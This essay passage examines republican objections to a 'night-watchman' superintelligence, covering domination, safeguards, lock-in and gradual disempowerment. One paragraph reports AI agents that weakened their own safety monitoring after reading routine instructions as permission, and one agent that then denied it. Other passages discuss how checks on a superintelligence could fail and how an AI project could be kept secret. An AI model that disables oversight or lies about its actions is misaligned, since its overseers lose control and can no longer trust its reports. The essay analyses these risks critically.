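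Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an inability into a superintelligence, or that a mind with fixed limits on its desires would really be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. But Sparrow also worries that an AI with a permanent idea of our interests could not correct that idea if it were wrong, and this problem is harder to dismiss.

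Luck's main reply is that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, could also interfere at will, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, and that no wise and kind alien civilisation has the power to interfere on Earth.

Luck would rather give up the first premise. He imagines a decadent humanity that sets out to destroy every civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In his view, a superintelligence that could stop this would be better than one that could not, even though it would dominate us. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

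The example is persuasive about the aliens, who would otherwise be at humanity's mercy. It is less helpful about whom to trust, because people could not check whether the AI's reasons were the right ones. Luck is not particularly confident that they would be. He compares the AI to parents, whose power over their children nobody could remove entirely without spoiling family life. But children grow up, and laws that limited parents' power have made children better off. The comparison with God is also imperfect, because people have no say in whether God exists but can decline to build the AI.

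A better reply may come from within republicanism. Republicans hold that law can make people freer, because without it they are at the mercy of whoever is strongest. Governments with nuclear weapons already have that kind of power over people in other countries, who cannot vote them out. A night-watchman AI that restrained those governments would replace several masters with one, which could make people freer if they could control it. Non-domination is also only one good among several, and even Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. A threat of extinction that only the AI could prevent might be one such circumstance.

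### Hanson, Yudkowsky and George Washington

Robin Hanson made a more political version of the complaint. He warned that many people would treat building an all-powerful AI as an act of war, however good its values. In the 2008 discussion below *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He also rejected the idea that "I choose not to control you" is a form of control.

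Yudkowsky is right that leaving people alone is different from ordering them about, but republicans also care about who gets to make that choice. Washington gave up his power to give orders when he resigned his command after the war, and again when he left the presidency. If he had kept the army and only promised not to use it, Americans would have had good reason to worry. Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which vanishes when people no longer need it, would eventually give up its power too, but until then people would be relying on its judgement of when they had stopped needing it.

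Hanson's objection also applies before the AI has any power. One commenter suggested that if the AI took two years to become powerful and people noticed it after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy might avoid a war, but by keeping the people with the most reason to object from finding out in time.

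### Safeguards for a night watchman

Openness between governments would answer part of Hanson's complaint. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the major powers agree on a document that sets out the AI's duties. They then make the AI's training transparent, so that each can verify that it learned from the agreed document and that nobody has hidden a back door. The author is unsure whether this is too much to expect, and hopes for a process that the powers trust "mostly but not entirely".

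If China and the United States trusted each other less than that, they might build two watchmen, a Chinese one to oversee the United States and its allies and an American one to oversee everyone else. The post doesn't say what would happen if the two watchmen disagreed about Taiwan.

Changing the AI watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the major powers. The rules would not name those powers, because the United States and China may not be important in a hundred years. The researcher Rose Hadshar compares naming them to still being bound by an old treaty that gave the Vatican significant power. Requiring consensus would stop any one power from changing the AI to serve its own purposes, but it would also give each power a veto. A watchman that turned out to favour one power could therefore stay in place for as long as that power liked.

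Pettit's list can serve as a checklist for this proposal and for Forethought's plan to put a watchman on every space probe.

| Republican check | Night watchman for the Earth | Night watchman on every probe |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A specification that the major powers agree on | A universal code |
| Representation | Major powers only | Possibly a vote by everyone |
| Limited term | No fixed date; retirement by consensus | Optional, in the very distant future |
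| General laws | Yes, with a court or panel for unclear cases | Yes, a short list of prohibitions |
| Divided powers | Possibly separate systems to decide, check and act | Possibly different designs enforcing one code |
| Public reasons for decisions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Citizens who can challenge decisions | Not specified | Not specified, apart from voting to change the code |

This is a better record than that of Nozick's minimal state, which has no constitution. But in a republic, other people enforce the checks. A president who loses an election has to leave because soldiers and officials will obey the winner. The watchman would need no soldiers or officials, so an amendment or an expiry date would work only if the watchman complied.

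Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature, for example, can see that a central bank is failing and take back its powers. Holding a superintelligence to account, correcting it and contesting its decisions would all depend on people's ability to understand what it was doing, so these checks would tend to fail together. Rost thinks domination by something permanently more capable than us calls for a new theory, not just better institutions.

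Forethought admits that identical watchmen would be a single point of vulnerability in its plan, because all of them would share any bug. Using different designs would reduce that danger but increase the chance that at least one was flawed. If each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere leaves a 1% chance that every watchman is flawed. With ten designs, that chance is negligible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Ten designs are therefore much safer if the main danger is that the watchmen become tyrants everywhere, but one design is safer if a single badly guarded colony could destroy the universe.

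Forethought also calls the plan "a lock-in event". A broad code that was hard to change could prevent moral progress, and Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws for ever. But rogue colonists could get around a code that was too narrow, or rewrite one that was too easy to change. Distance makes bad rules harder to repeal, since news travels no faster than light. If people on Earth voted to repeal one, colonists in the Andromeda galaxy would live under it for another two million years or so.

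Forethought would not trust any present government with this much surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It hopes that people will eventually build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit, and would probably oppose the plan without it. This condition is harder to meet than it may appear, because a proof can establish that a system follows its specification, but not that the specification matches what its signatories understood it to mean.

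Present AI systems do not come close to such restraint. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two recent incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both cases, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later denied what it had done. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

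Because the agents were doing ordinary work and people found out, the incidents are better evidence of how an AI might exceed a narrow remit than of whether it would try to seize power. The people who wrote the instructions presumably did not expect anyone to read them as permission to weaken monitoring. The specification for a night-watchman AI would have to cover far more situations, which would leave more room for such misreadings. The false denial is a problem for any arrangement that relies on an AI's account of its own conduct. Separate branches would help with this only if the checking branch did not make the same mistakes as the acting branch.

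### Losing influence when nobody interferes

People could also lose control of their societies even if every AI kept within its limits. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment". In Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, AI outcompetes people at their jobs and in making culture, and people become less able to steer the economy and culture as they become less necessary to both. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will first lose work to teams of humans and AI. More efficient teams may outcompete others even if their work reflects human values less well.

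Governments could become less responsive for a similar reason. They depend on citizens' work and support, which gives them a reason to listen. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a state that lives off AI to one that lives off oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman are in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison is more apt with this error corrected, because Saudi citizens can be comfortable and still have very little say in how they are governed.

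*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because culture forms the values that people bring to politics. If AI distorts those values, people will make worse political choices, regulate the economy badly and adopt still more AI. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already done this kind of damage to whole societies, but it cites a work from 2014, which is thin support for such a large claim. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't require an AI to give anyone orders.

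According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might lose all real influence while remaining numerous and prosperous and keeping their formal authority, so the result could look like a success. The paper counts this loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People can depend on others without losing political power, as patients do on surgeons, and the paper does not assume that depending on AI must lead to a permanent loss of influence.

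Later work has questioned parts of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is reasonable at present but could prove wrong. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers companies run by AIs and owned by people, answers that the profits of automation have to go somewhere and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. That is probably right, but political remedies work only while voters still have influence. For this reason, *Position* urges governments to pass the tax it proposes early, before they lose the incentive.

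A night watchman AI would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment. One reader of the original proposal listed it among the catastrophes that could still happen, though enforced peace might make the problem easier by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically. The watchman would have no aggressor to stop, because firms would be choosing cheaper AI workers, readers better AI stories and ministers more reliable AI advisers, and each choice might be reasonable. To prevent the outcome, the watchman would have to interfere in many voluntary decisions. If it kept to its remit, people could gradually lose the ability to govern themselves and would be largely correct to say that this had happened by itself.
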